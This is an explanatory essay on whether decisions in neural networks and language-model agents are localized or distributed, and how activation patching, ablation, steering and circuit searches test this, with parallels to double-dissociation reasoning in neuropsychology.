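# Can distributed decision mechanisms in neural networks be edited or steered reliably?

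## What it means for a decision to be localized or distributed

A language model agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It receives a description of its situation, usually writes out some reasoning, emits an action such as a move in a game or a call to a search tool, and then receives the result. Sometimes an agent picks the wrong action so regularly that its operator wants to change that one choice and keep everything else. Retraining the whole model is expensive and can disrupt behaviour that was fine. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, often try instead to find the part of the network that produces the choice and change only that part. This requires that such a part exists. A decision is localized if its cause lies in one small, identifiable set of parts that other parts cannot replace, and distributed if its cause is spread over many parts,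 so that no such set exists.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, move through text mazes one step at a time towards a goal square. In some mazes a locked door blocked the way, and the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, which now had no use, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. Where in the network would someone need to make a change to stop the agent from going after the useless key without harming its ability to fetch a useful one?

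### The parts of a transformer, and ways to intervene on them

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token has a position in the sequence. At every position the network keeps a running vector, a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and it updates that vector in a series of layers. Each layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads bring in information from other positions. Feed-forward blocks transform the vector at one position without looking at the others. Both add their output to the stream and overwrite nothing, so the stream after layer n is a plain sum:

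hₙ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

Here h₀ is the token's starting vector, a₁ is what the attention heads of layer 1 added, m₁ is what its feed-forward block added, and so on. The formula leaves out a rescaling step. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, outputs one of those tokens, appends it to the text and starts again. An agent's reasoning and actions are both strings of such tokens.

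An intervention needs a target layer, component and token position. The most informative intervention for locating a cause is activation patching, which Millière and Buckner (2024) explain with capital cities in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. Researchers run the model on "The capital of France is" and save its internal states. They then run it on the same sentence about Germany, but swap in one saved state from the French run. If this changes the answer from Berlin to Paris, the answer depends on information in that state. Ablation is a cruder method that removes or neutralizes a component to see what fails, much as neurologists learn from brain lesions.

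Two other interventions are used to control the model's behavior. A steering vector is a direction added to the model's internal states while it runs. Researchers often compute it by taking the average state when the model does the wanted thing, subtracting the average state when it does not, and multiplying the difference by a chosen strength. A weight edit is a targeted change to the model's parameters that lasts after the run ends.

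A probe, by contrast, is a small classifier trained to predict some piece of information, such as the position of the goal, from the model's internal states without changing them. If it succeeds, the information is present in those states, but the model may not use it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument could recover the word from the ripples, but that wouldn't show that the pond represents the word.

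### Spread across units

A decision can be distributed in at least four ways: across units, layers, interchangeable pathways, and token positions. These are easy to confuse, but each causes different interventions to fail.

The idea about units is the oldest and comes from connectionism, the school of cognitive science that models the mind with networks of simple, neuron-like elements. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, called a representation local if each entity has its own unit. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in representing many entities. Discover (2009) gave the standard illustration, a football crowd that forms images by holding up coloured squares. Each image takes many spectators, and one spectator may hold up the same colour in several images.

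Hinton and colleagues pointed out that an inactive pattern exists nowhere in such a network. The connection strengths can recreate it, but each connection helps to store many patterns, so a given memory has no separate location. In their example, a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions becomes more likely to infer that gorillas like onions too, because the new fact alters connections that the pattern for gorillas also uses. They counted this automatic generalization as a virtue, but for someone editing weights it is a side effect. Philosophers have since asked whether such a network can hold beliefs that can be changed separately.

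Hinton and colleagues expected separate modules for very different kinds of content, such as mental images and sentence structures, with distributed patterns inside each module. They described this arrangement as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". So a researcher may well find the region that handles choosing a move but no unit in it that stands for "left".

Researchers soon used "distributed" to mean different things. LibreTexts' textbook chapter *Local versus Distributed Representations* summarizes the philosopher Tim van Gelder's 1991 survey of these uses. Some connectionists meant only that a representation is extended, using many units to represent one item. Others meant coarse coding, in which each unit responds to a broad range of things, the ranges overlap, and pooling the responses gives precision. Van Gelder thought both definitions too weak and settled on superposition,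 in which the same resources represent several items at once. His thesis, *Distributed Representation*, treats superposition as the essence of distribution. Superposition comes in degrees and has limits. A Hopfield network, a simple model of memory, can hold only about 0.18 distinct memories per unit, or roughly 180 in 1,000 units.

Van Gelder's distinction between extension and superposition affects whether a decision can be edited in isolation. A decision that is merely extended occupies many units but shares none of them, so with enough effort one could change them all without disturbing anything else. If the decision is superposed, it shares its units with other content, and changing those units wholesale also changes that content.

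Interpretability researchers now use "superposition" for a more specific hypothesis. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define it as a network representing more features than its internal states have dimensions, which forces features to share neurons. Single neurons in language models do often respond to several unrelated concepts, and this observation is well established. Superposition is less certain as the explanation, since neurons can behave this way even when there are enough of them for each feature to have its own.

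Some researchers disagreed that single units are the wrong place to look. In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, Bowers restates an argument from a 2009 paper that single neurons in the brain may code for familiar categories, such as a well-known person (a "grandmother cell" stands for one's grandmother), an object or a word. Plaut and McClelland (2010) replied in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* that the proposal doesn't define what counts as one thing, such as whether each tulip in a vase or each piece of toast gets its own neuron. Bowers answered that one neuron for tulips in general would do, unless the person can tell a particular tulip from the rest. That seems a fair answer about the tulips, but it leaves open where one familiar category stops and the next begins.

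Plaut and McClelland also point out that a code is local or distributed only relative to a set of entities, which is true whoever is right about the brain. In a classic model of reading, the units for letters are local with respect to letters and distributed with respect to words. Showing that a neuron responds to only one thing would also require testing it on everything. A unit that perfectly separates "left" from "right" in a maze may also be active for many things that the maze never presents. Plaut and McClelland add that networks learn denser or sparser codes depending on the task, so experiments have to determine how a network encodes any particular decision.

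### A worked example with two units

Suppose a maze agent has two units, A and B, and goes left when A is more active and right when B is more active. The units also encode the distance to the goal. Their activities (A, B) are as follows.

| Distance to goal | Agent goes left | Agent goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Near | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Middle | (5, 3) | (3, 5) |
| Far | (7, 5) | (5, 7) |

Neither unit alone determines the choice. When A is 3, the agent may be going left (near) or right (middle), and a value of 5 is also ambiguous. The best guess from A alone is correct in four of the six cases, and B does no better. But the difference A − B is +2 in every left case and −2 in every right case, so the choice lies along the direction (1, −1). The distance lies along (1, 1), because the sum A + B is 4, 8 or 12 depending on the distance, whichever way the agent goes. The same two units represent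 both the choice and the distance, which is superposition in van Gelder's sense.

Ablating A, by setting it to zero, makes the agent go right in all six cases, and an experimenter who stopped there would call A the "left unit". Yet A is more active when the agent goes right far from the goal than when it goes left near it. Patching A has inconsistent effects. In the middle-distance case where the agent goes right, (3, 5), we can replace A with its value from a run where the agent went left. If that run was near the goal, A stays at 3 and nothing changes. If it was at middle distance, A becomes 5 and the units tie. If it was far away, A becomes 7 and the agent turns left.

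Steering along the right direction avoids these problems. In state (5, 3), the agent goes left. Adding (−2, 2) changes the state to (3, 5), which makes the agent go right and leaves the distance unchanged, because the sum is still 8. Adding (2, 2), a vector of the same length, gives (7, 5), so the agent still goes left but now represents the goal as far away. Careful studies therefore include a matched random control, which repeats the intervention with a random direction of equal length, to test whether the direction mattered or only the size of the change.

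*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives the general theory behind the example. Ordinary interventions replace a whole variable, so they cannot isolate a quantity carried jointly by several overlapping variables. The solution is to translate the units into new variables, intervene on those, and translate back. In the example, the new variables are the sum S and the difference D. Keeping S at 8 and setting D to −2 gives A = (S + D)/2 = 3 and B = (S − D)/2 = 5.

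*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) concludes from the overlap of concepts on neurons that attempts to localize a concept in a specific part of a network will typically fail. That is about right for neurons, but it does not follow for directions, and a decision distributed over units can still be quite easy to change. Real networks are harder than the example. The direction is unknown and lies in a space of thousands of dimensions, and other features may be only roughly at right angles to it, so a change along one slightly changes the others. Some contents do not lie along a straight line at all. Arghal and colleagues, for example, found that their agent encoded its map of the maze non-linearly. Barez and colleagues treat the idea that concepts are directions as a useful approximation for some settings.

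### Spread across layers, pathways and positions

Steering along a good direction at one layer may still fail if the decision builds up gradually across layers. Suppose ten layers each add 0.3 to an agent's preference for left over right, for a total of 3.0. Ablating one layer leaves 2.7, and the agent still goes left. If we instead patch in layers from a run where each added 0.3 in favour of right, each patched layer shifts the total by 0.6, so reversing the choice takes six of the ten. Every layer affects the total, but no single layer determines the choice. In a real network, the layers also affect one another, so their contributions would not stay fixed. Researchers have found a single direction that steers refusal, a model's tendency to turn down harmful requests, but Barez and colleagues warn that the model may also encode refusal in other layers and components.

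Interchangeable pathways produce more misleading results. If either of two routes is enough to produce the choice, ablating only one of them changes nothing, and a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Later components can also compensate for an ablated one. Interpretability researchers call this the hydra effect, and it violates what neuropsychologists call the locality assumption, that undamaged parts go on working as before. A circuit is the subset of components and connections that researchers say carries out a behaviour. Barez and colleagues name redundant pathways as one reason circuits are seldom complete. A circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour, and components outside it may handle the unusual cases.

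Token positions matter most for agents, because an action often takes several tokens and the network computes each at its own position. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) measures the effect of patching different positions for the command "mv f", which moves a file. Patching the last token of the prompt changed only the probability of "mv", and patching the tokens of the command changed only the probability of the file name. The last prompt token accounted for 0.27 of the total effect in Qwen3-8B and 0.30 in Qwen3.5-9B, and the command tokens accounted for the rest. Intervening only at the end of the prompt could therefore change what the agent does to a file, but not which file it acts on.

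The model's own written reasoning adds many more positions. Once an agent has written "I should get the key first", that sentence becomes part of its input, and attention heads can attend to it at every later step. An intervention may therefore remove the plan from one internal state but leave it in the text. Arghal and colleagues also found that probes could recover broader spatial cues and longer plans from the internal states before the reasoning, while the states after it were more focused on the next move.

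### A spread-out computation with a compact result

It can still be possible to change a distributed decision at one place, because a result computed across many layers can end up in a single vector. In the example with ten layers, each layer contributes a tenth of the preference. Because the residual stream is a sum, the vector after the tenth layer contains the whole 3.0, and one intervention there can reverse the preference. This works as long as later layers don't use information from other positions to compute the choice again.

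For a single token, such a compact state always exists. The next token depends only on the final vector at the last position, so replacing that vector always changes the output. But this edit is nearly useless because it amounts to replacing the output token by hand. Editing a compact state is valuable further upstream, where the choice has already formed but the rest of the network can still use the edited choice, for example to write the correct file name or the right arguments for a different tool. Whether a given decision passes through such a state is an empirical question, and much of the practical problem of editing decisions depends on the answer.

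The search for a decision mechanism involves three separate questions: where the information can be read, where the model uses it, and where an intervention works. A probe shows only where the information can be read. Patching and ablation give evidence about where the model uses it, subject to the complications above. A successful intervention does not establish where the model uses the information because, as Barez and colleagues note, steering can produce the desired behaviour through pathways that the model does not ordinarily rely on.

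*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) shows how far the results of probing and steering can diverge. Both were tested on the residual stream over the last stretch of an agent's reasoning, up to 12 tokens. A non-linear probe there could predict how decisively the agent would favour one action over others, with a rank correlation of 0.771 (1 would be perfect). A baseline that used only the length of the reasoning reached 0.644, so some of that correlation could be achieved from length alone. Adding a steering direction associated with a particular action at the same site produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random direction of equal length. Changes to the text of the reasoning had strong effects. The study concludes only that these interventions failed to control the action from that site, and the agent may still use the information there. The probe and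 the steering also had different targets, since the probe predicted how firmly the agent would choose and the steering was meant to change what it chose.

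## Testing whether a decision depends on one place in the network

Activation patching gives more direct evidence than a probe about what a model uses, but it takes more care to apply to an action than to a factual answer such as the capital of France. A maze often has two equally good moves, and the agent sometimes makes a bad one, so it is easy to misread why an action changed or stayed the same.

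### How to patch a decision

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual set-up, in which the model processes an original input and an altered one that lacks the information of interest. If the test concerns a decision, the altered input should also call for a different action, so that a successful patch produces a specific new action and not just confusion. A full test then goes as follows.

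1. Build pairs of inputs that differ in one detail and have different correct actions, for example two mazes that are identical except that the goal is above the agent in one and to its left in the other. No action may be correct in both. If "left" is also a good move in the first maze, an agent that goes left after the patch might have gone left anyway.
2. Run the model on both inputs without intervening, and keep only the pairs it gets right. If the agent never worked out the second maze, its state from that maze cannot carry the right move.
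3. Choose the sites. Good candidates are the tokens that describe the changed detail, the tokens just before the model acts, and some positions in between.
4. Patch in both directions, from the first input to the second and back.
5. Start with one layer at a time, then try groups of neighbouring layers, then all layers together.
6. Add controls. A patch between two inputs with the same correct action should leave the action alone, and a state from an unrelated input should not produce the paired input's action.

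The direction of patching matters most when the altered input has no correct action. Patching a state from the altered run into the original run then tests whether the original action needs the state it replaces. Patching a state from the original run into the altered run tests whether that state is enough to restore the action. These tests can give different results when pathways are interchangeable, because disrupting one pathway changes nothing, while restoring one may be enough to bring the action back. When both inputs have a correct action, every patch removes one signal and adds another, so it mixes the two tests.

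### The grid-world experiment

Arghal and colleagues followed most of this procedure with GPT-OSS-20B. They used their smallest mazes, 7 by 7 squares, and moved either the agent or the goal to make each pair. They kept only pairs in which the two mazes had no optimal action in common and the agent chose an optimal action in both. They patched the residual stream at four sites: all the tokens of the written-out maze, only the tokens of the squares that had changed, the last tokens before the reasoning, and the last tokens after it. They had good reason to try the tokens after the reasoning, because a probe had predicted the next move from them correctly in 66% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing.

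Arghal and colleagues replaced the state at layer 7, 15 or 23 at each site, in both directions. The action changed in 0 of 456 runs. When they replaced the states at all layers at once, the action always changed, although their main text limits this result to the maze tokens and the token immediately before the action. In a control where the correct action was the same in both mazes, the agent kept its action in all 144 runs. They call the experiments preliminary and conclude that the information behind the choice is not causally localized in any single layer they tested. They add that the results are consistent with that information being distributed across layers.

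A patch at one layer can fail even when the patched state carries the right information. Suppose the goal is above the agent, and we patch "the goal is on the left" into the goal's tokens at layer 15. Attention heads in earlier layers may already have copied "the goal is above" to other positions, which the patch doesn't change. If we instead patch the tokens after the reasoning, attention heads in the remaining layers can read the unpatched maze and add "above" to the stream again. The agent's written reasoning is another source of the original information, and Arghal and colleagues note that the probability of the action token approaches 1 once that reasoning is complete. These failures are not examples of the hydra effect, because the undamaged parts of the network keep working as before.

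The 456 failures do not rule out a decision that depends on one place in the network. GPT-OSS-20B has 24 layers, so layer 23 is the last or second to last, depending on whether the count starts at zero. A change to the maze tokens there can hardly affect the action, because almost no attention remains to carry it to later positions. The same is probably true of the tokens after the reasoning, because the agent answers in a fixed format with several characters before the direction word, and the network computes that word at a later position. That leaves layers 7 and 15 as the real tests. If the choice passed through a compact state that formed at layer 9 and that other positions had read by layer 12, both patches would have missed it.

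The runs were also spread across 24 combinations of four sites, three layers and two directions, which leaves 19 runs for each combination if the researchers divided them evenly. Zero successes in 19 independent runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 15%. The pooled result rules out that single-layer patches commonly work across these sites, but it is weaker evidence about any one site.

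The success of all-layer patching is weaker evidence about how the model decides than it seems. If we replace the states of all the maze's tokens at every layer, each later position reads what it would have read from a prompt containing the other maze. As long as the rest of the text is the same, the agent must then act as it did in the other maze, and the researchers had already selected mazes where it acted correctly. At the token immediately before the action, replacing every layer includes the final vector, which determines the output by itself. The first patch is therefore nearly the same as replacing the input, and the second as replacing the output. The control is useful for these patches because it shows that patching does not in itself scramble the agent's behaviour. For single-layer patches, the control's result was almost guaranteed, since those patches never changed an action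 anyway.

The experiment therefore tested patching one layer and all layers, but nothing in between. Patching groups of two, four or eight layers would show whether the information passes through a narrow band of layers or persists across the whole network. Arghal and colleagues say that the smallest effective intervention still has to be found. So far, their results show only that replacing any one of the three tested layers at these sites was not enough to change the move. It is plausible that the information is distributed across layers, but also that the decision depends on an untested layer or that the agent had already written down its answer.

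### A board game in which one layer was enough

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, got a very different result with tic-tac-toe. They trained small language models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, and then patched one with 28 layers. They built 100 pairs of boards that differed only in the position of one opposing piece. Both boards in a pair had the same player to move, but each had a different single best move. While the model played on one board, the receiver, the researchers replaced its state at the answer position with its state from the other board, the donor.

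| Intervention | Donor's best move played |
|---|---|
| None | 10 of 100 |
| Patch from the paired board, layer 25 | 66 of 100 |
| Patch from an unrelated board, layer 25 | 12 of 100 (the unrelated board's move) |
| Patch from the paired board, layer 13, 17 or 21 | No change in behaviour |

The researchers kept the pairs that the model got wrong. Without a patch, the model played the receiver's best move on 72 of the 100 boards. A donor state is unlikely to supply a best move that the model did not find on the donor board. So if the model did about as well on the donor boards, 66 is close to the most that any patch could achieve.

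This is good evidence that the state at layer 25 determines the move, but that layer is only three layers before the final vector, where a patch would always transfer the donor's move. The contrast with layer 21, where the same patch did nothing, is more interesting. Between those two layers, information about the board reaches the answer position in a form that determines the move. The model may work out the move there, or it may do so much earlier, at the tokens that describe the board, with attention heads in the last layers only copying the result to the answer position. Patching the board tokens layer by layer would help distinguish these possibilities.

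Nagar and Tan also tried steering at each of six layers, using the difference between the model's average states when X was to move and when O was. The model uses separate numbers for X's and O's moves, so successful steering would have been easy to see. The output never switched from one player's numbers to the other's, although random directions of the same length disrupted it when they were large enough. The researchers conclude from both interventions that the decision is located in the late layers.

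The steering result supports that conclusion only negatively, by showing that pushing along this one direction does not change whose move the model plays. It leaves open where the model chooses the square. The patching experiment could not test the player's turn, because the same player was to move on both boards of every pair. Nagar and Tan connect the two results through another finding. After training, the difference between X's and O's turns faded as a dominant pattern in the middle layers and returned in the late ones. But it was already strong again at layers 17 and 18, and patches at layers 17 and 21 had no effect, so the pattern's return does not line up very closely with the layer where the move becomes changeable.

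The two game experiments are compatible. Nagar and Tan patched a late layer at the position where the model produces its move. In their single-layer runs, Arghal and colleagues patched the maze and the ends of the prompt and reasoning, so other positions could still supply the original information. Patching a single late layer at the exact position of the direction word might well have worked in the maze too.

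Some networks have a designated place for the information behind a choice. Askari, Teymourian and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*, studied LEHD, a network that plans a tour one stop at a time and receives separate vectors for the starting point, the current stop and the unvisited stops. They replaced one vector with an average and found that the immediate choice relied strongly on the current stop, while the starting point had a broader influence on the later route. To learn whether the starting point's direction or distance mattered, they also patched in other stops in its place, some differing mainly in direction and others mainly in distance. Language models have no vector reserved for the current place in a plan, so researchers have to find out whether anything in the network serves that purpose.

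### Several circuits for one task

Researchers can also look for a local cause by searching for a circuit. They draw the network as a graph, with its components as nodes and an edge wherever one component reads what another has written to the residual stream. An algorithm then removes as many edges as it can while the model still performs the task. Two papers from 2026, both co-authored by Jingcheng Niu, show why getting different edges from repeated searches is not enough evidence that the behaviour has no localized circuit.

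In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with GPT-2, a small, early language model, and a standard task about names. Given "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", the model should give "Anna" a higher probability than "Tom". The researchers wanted circuits that were faithful (they perform the task), sparse (they have few edges) and complete (the rest of the network cannot perform the task without them). They used a strict kind of circuit called a sheaf, which has to work while every other edge in the network is set to zero.

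To find different circuits on purpose, they ran a search, saved its edges, and searched again with a penalty for reusing them. The second search minimized

L = L_fidelity + λ₁ L_sparsity + λ₂ L_complete + λ₃ L_overlap

where the first three terms penalize wrong answers, extra edges and leftover ability outside the circuit, and the last adds a cost for each edge that the earlier circuit already contains. The λs set how much each term counts.

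The search produced two circuits, A with 1,158 edges and B with 1,289, out of roughly 32,500. Both got every example right, but they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of all the edges in either. That overlap is small, but it is about double the 46 or so edges that two random sets of those sizes would share. Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance. On eight other tasks the overlap was between 5% and 11%. After 20 searches on the names task, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit. Without the penalty, varying only the random starting points still reduced that number to 20.

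These results refute the idea that a circuit search finds the only circuit for a task. Chen and colleagues also argue that the alternative circuits are all active during normal operation, unlike backup components that become active after damage. Their own figures make that harder to accept. Removing circuit A from the network leaves 1,193 of circuit B's 1,289 edges in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%, slightly worse than guessing. So B works perfectly alone but cannot take over from A in the full network. Either the network's other edges interfere with B, or B needs the 96 edges it shares with A.

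Other results in the paper suggest that shared edges matter a great deal. The 11 edges common to all 20 circuits achieve over 90% accuracy by themselves, and a subset of three achieves 86.7%. These three form a chain from the input through the first feed-forward block and one attention head to the output. Removing any one of them from the otherwise intact model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two lowers it to about 31%. This is odd because removing one edge already breaks the chain, so the drop after removing a second must involve other routes through the network.

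Chen and colleagues still deny that the three edges are indispensable. When they split the task by the order in which the names appear and searched each version separately, they found good circuits without any of the three. But they found no circuit without them that exceeded 80% accuracy on the two versions together. Whether the task has an essential core thus depends on whether we count it as one task or two. A similar question arises for an agent, because what its operator counts as one decision, such as "pick up the key", may be several separate decisions in the network.

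How much the circuits overlap also depends on how strictly a circuit is defined. One search method, Edge Pruning, found circuits that overlapped by as little as 6% when it only had to preserve the right answer, but by at least 34% when it had to preserve the model's whole distribution over next tokens. Chen and colleagues attribute the higher overlap to edges that the stricter goal keeps but the task does not need. The difference also means that part of the variety among circuits comes from the looser requirement. The circuits they compared also differ much more in their edges than in their nodes. They consist largely of the same components connected differently, so an intervention on a whole attention head may well affect several circuits at once.

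The paper also gives a mathematical argument that alternative circuits should exist. It treats a circuit's effect on the output as the sum of its edges' separate effects, which is a reasonable approximation only for small changes. There are C(E, s) ways to choose s edges from E, while only a limited number of effects can be told apart at a given precision δ. If

C(E, s) > (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)ᴰ

then at least two circuits must have nearly the same effect. B is the largest effect of a single edge, and D is the number of prompts times the number of output values for each.

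This works for a very small set of prompts, but the right-hand side grows exponentially with the number of prompts. The proof counts one edge per attention head or feed-forward block, which gives 156 edges in GPT-2 and at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. With 100 prompts and two output values each, the right-hand side is at least 2²⁰⁰, so the guarantee no longer applies. The counting also shows only that two circuits agree with each other, and their agreement with the full model is an assumption. The experiments are therefore much better evidence than the theorem.

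### Different circuits with a shared core

Makou and colleagues asked whether circuits that look different also do different things. They had models copy from a sequence of unrelated words. After "A B C D … A B C", for example, the model should continue with "D". They varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They ran three searches for each condition in each of five Pythia models, a family of open research models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and obtained 75 circuits.

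Circuits for rare words were generally larger, and circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. But the edges that appeared in only one band also improved accuracy on the others. In the largest model, adding them to the edges common to all five conditions raised accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.76 on the band they came from and by 0.73 on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by 0.01. Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization", a structural difference without a corresponding difference in function.

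Repeating the search on the same band produced almost as much variety. In the largest model, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three searches, yet each circuit did about equally well on the data from the others. The search removes edges greedily, and when several can do the same job, small differences in the examples determine which one it keeps.

The size of the shared core depends heavily on how strictly it is defined. Edges present in all five conditions recovered 71% of the full circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Edges present in at least three of the five recovered at least 99% in every model except the smallest, so the stricter definition hid most of the mechanism shared across conditions in the largest model. The core also makes sense as a mechanism because it contains many attention heads that look at the previous token and many induction heads,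 which find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and copy what came next.

Researchers often test a circuit by preserving every outgoing edge of its components, including edges that the search rejected. Makou and colleagues found that this raised accuracy by up to 0.85 compared with preserving only the selected edges. This test can make an incomplete circuit look sufficient, and it hides the differences between alternative circuits.

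Finding one small circuit does not show that a behaviour has only one cause, since a second search may find another with few of the same edges. The behaviour may still have a common mechanism even if searches find many different circuits. Chen and colleagues looked for edges that all 20 of their circuits shared, which is the kind of strict test that understated the core in the largest Pythia model. A natural next experiment would be to look for edges that appear in more than half of their circuits.

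To support the claim that a behaviour has no localized circuit, researchers would need to run the circuit search repeatedly, take the edges that most searches agree on, and show that these edges can't produce the behaviour alone and that removing them doesn't break it. Neither paper shows this for its tasks, and the copying results are evidence against the claim. A shared core may still not be easy to edit, though. The Pythia circuits contain roughly 400 to 3,600 edges, so the edges they share may still run through many layers. Both papers also study how small models predict a single next word, whereas an agent may write a long chain of reasoning before it acts. Circuit searches on tool calls come closer to that situation.

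### What each outcome permits

The conclusions below assume that the test included the controls described above.

| Outcome | Strongest conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| A patch at one layer produces the donor's action, and an unrelated donor does not | That state carries information that can determine the action. The network may have computed it elsewhere. |
| Patches at single layers never change the action | None of the tested states is enough by itself. Other layers, positions and combinations remain possible. |
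| Only a patch at all layers changes the action | The patched positions can pass on the information. How it is spread across layers remains unknown. |
| Ablating one component changes nothing | The behaviour does not need that component while the others are intact. |
| Ablating either of two components changes nothing, but ablating both breaks the behaviour | The behaviour depends on the pair, and testing one at a time hides this. |
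| One small circuit performs the task alone | Those edges are sufficient. Other circuits may be sufficient too. |
| Repeated searches return circuits with few common edges | The search has not identified a unique circuit. The circuits may still share a core. |
| Edges common to most searches perform the task, and removing them breaks it | The behaviour has a common mechanism within the tested inputs, which may still cover many layers. |

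## What damage to a part shows about its function

Ablation relies on the same reasoning as the study of brain damage. When a patient loses one ability after an injury and keeps the others, the injured part may have been responsible for the lost ability. Neuropsychologists have debated for decades when that inference is justified, and connectionists have tested it by damaging networks they built themselves. Much of what they learned applies directly when ablating part of an agent changes its decision.

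### From a deficit to a component

In a single dissociation, damage impairs one task and spares another. This is weak evidence that the tasks depend on different parts, because one task may be harder. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice gave the example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones, from which nobody would infer that a separate part of the brain handles rare words.

In a double dissociation, one case of damage impairs task A and spares B, while another impairs B and spares A. Davies's *Double Dissociation* describes two well-known patients who fit this pattern. After brain surgery, HM could not form new long-term memories, but he could still repeat six digits. KF, who had a severe head injury, could recall only the first of two digits, but he learned new material normally. A difference in difficulty alone can't explain both patients, since each task would have to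 be harder than the other. KF's case also counted heavily against the leading model of the time, in which information reached long-term memory only through short-term memory.

The argument from such a pair to separate components has the following premises. Alfonso Caramazza stated the fourth and fifth in 1986.

1. Patient 1 performs task A normally and fails task B.
2. Patient 2 performs task B normally and fails task A.
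3. The mind consists of partly independent components.
4. Damage can remove or weaken components but not create new ones, and the undamaged components go on working as before. This is the locality assumption.
5. Both patients had the same components before their injuries.
6. No other explanation of the two deficits is as good.

A double dissociation shows only that some component matters for task A but not for task B, and some other component matters for B but not for A. In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, Chater compares a person who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts with a person who has the opposite allergy. The same digestive system handles both foods, and the two people differ in a few chemical details. Two of an agent's decisions could likewise doubly dissociate and still share nearly all their machinery.

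Davies argues that the last premise matters most, because the inference has always been to the best explanation rather than a proof. The fifth premise is easier to satisfy with a network than with patients, since a researcher can damage identical copies of one model as often as necessary. But satisfying it for one model does not establish it for another, or even for the same model trained again.

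The third premise can be false. Shallice pointed out that one patient may see well at 9 degrees from the centre of vision but not at 15, while another has the reverse problem. This is a double dissociation, but the patients have damage to different regions of one continuous map. Davies also discusses Karl Lashley's experiments on rats, which show how lesions affect an ability that has no special location. The rats lost the habit of telling bright from dark only after injury to one region of the cortex. Injury to any region impaired their habit of running a complex maze, provided that the injury covered more than about 15% of the cortex.

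Differences in severity can also produce a misleading pair of patients. Suppose that tasks A and B both depend on one component. Performance on A holds up well under moderate damage and then collapses, while performance on B declines steadily:

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Patient 1, 40% damage | 95% | 60% |
| Patient 2, 80% damage | 5% | 20% |

Two patients can seem to show a double dissociation when one just has more damage than the other. Suppose patient 1 is better at task A than at task B, and patient 2 is better at B than at A, but patient 1 beats patient 2 on both tasks. Shallice called such patterns resource artefacts. To rule them out, he compared the patients on each task, requiring patient 1 to do better than patient 2 on A and patient 2 to do better than patient 1 on B. Damage to a single component can't produce that pattern, as long as more damage never improves performance.

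### A lost category without a part for it

Farah (1994) argued in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain* that the locality assumption is probably false in general, because processing in the brain is graded, distributed and interactive, so damage in one place changes what happens elsewhere. One of her three examples was the loss of knowledge about living things. Patient JBR could identify 90% of pictures of nonliving things but only 6% of those of living things, and other patients had more trouble with nonliving things. The obvious explanation is that the brain stores the two categories in different places.

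Farah and McClelland (1991), in *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment*, built a network without separate parts for living and nonliving things. They first asked students to underline descriptions of appearance or function in dictionary definitions. Descriptions of appearance outnumbered those of function by 7.7 to 1 for living things, but only by 1.4 to 1 for nonliving things. The network therefore had 60 units for visual knowledge and 20 for functional knowledge, plus 24 for names and 24 for pictures. The ten living things used an average of about 16 visual units and 2 functional units each, while the ten nonliving things used about 9 visual units and 7 functional units each.

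The researchers trained the network to produce the right name for each picture and the right picture for each name. They then destroyed a random share of either the visual or the functional units and tested it again. These are some of the results, averaged over five lesions of each kind:

| Units destroyed | Correct for living things | Correct for nonliving things |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
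| Visual, 40% | 86% | 91% |
| Visual, 80% | 22% | 80% |
| Visual, 99% | 5% | 73% |
| Functional, 40% | 100% | 93% |
| Functional, 80% | 100% | 87% |
| Functional, 99% | 100% | 73% |

Damage to the visual units mainly impaired the network's performance on living things, and damage to the functional units impaired only its performance on nonliving things. The network had no separate part for each category, though someone who saw these results without knowing its design might well conclude that it did. The results for nonliving things are a reason to doubt that conclusion, because losing nearly all the visual units impaired performance on them exactly as much as losing nearly all the functional units. The dissociation passes Shallice's stricter test only if we compare different amounts of damage, such as 40% of the visual units with 99% of the functional ones. It then correctly implies that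 more than one component is involved, but it doesn't show what those components do.

Many of the patients also did not know what animals do or what people use them for, which was a problem for this account because losing only visual knowledge should have spared that knowledge. One patient, for example, was poor at knowing which animal provides wool. Farah and McClelland therefore measured how well the functional units reproduced their correct pattern after visual damage. The pattern deteriorated for both living and nonliving things, but more for living things, even though every functional unit was intact.

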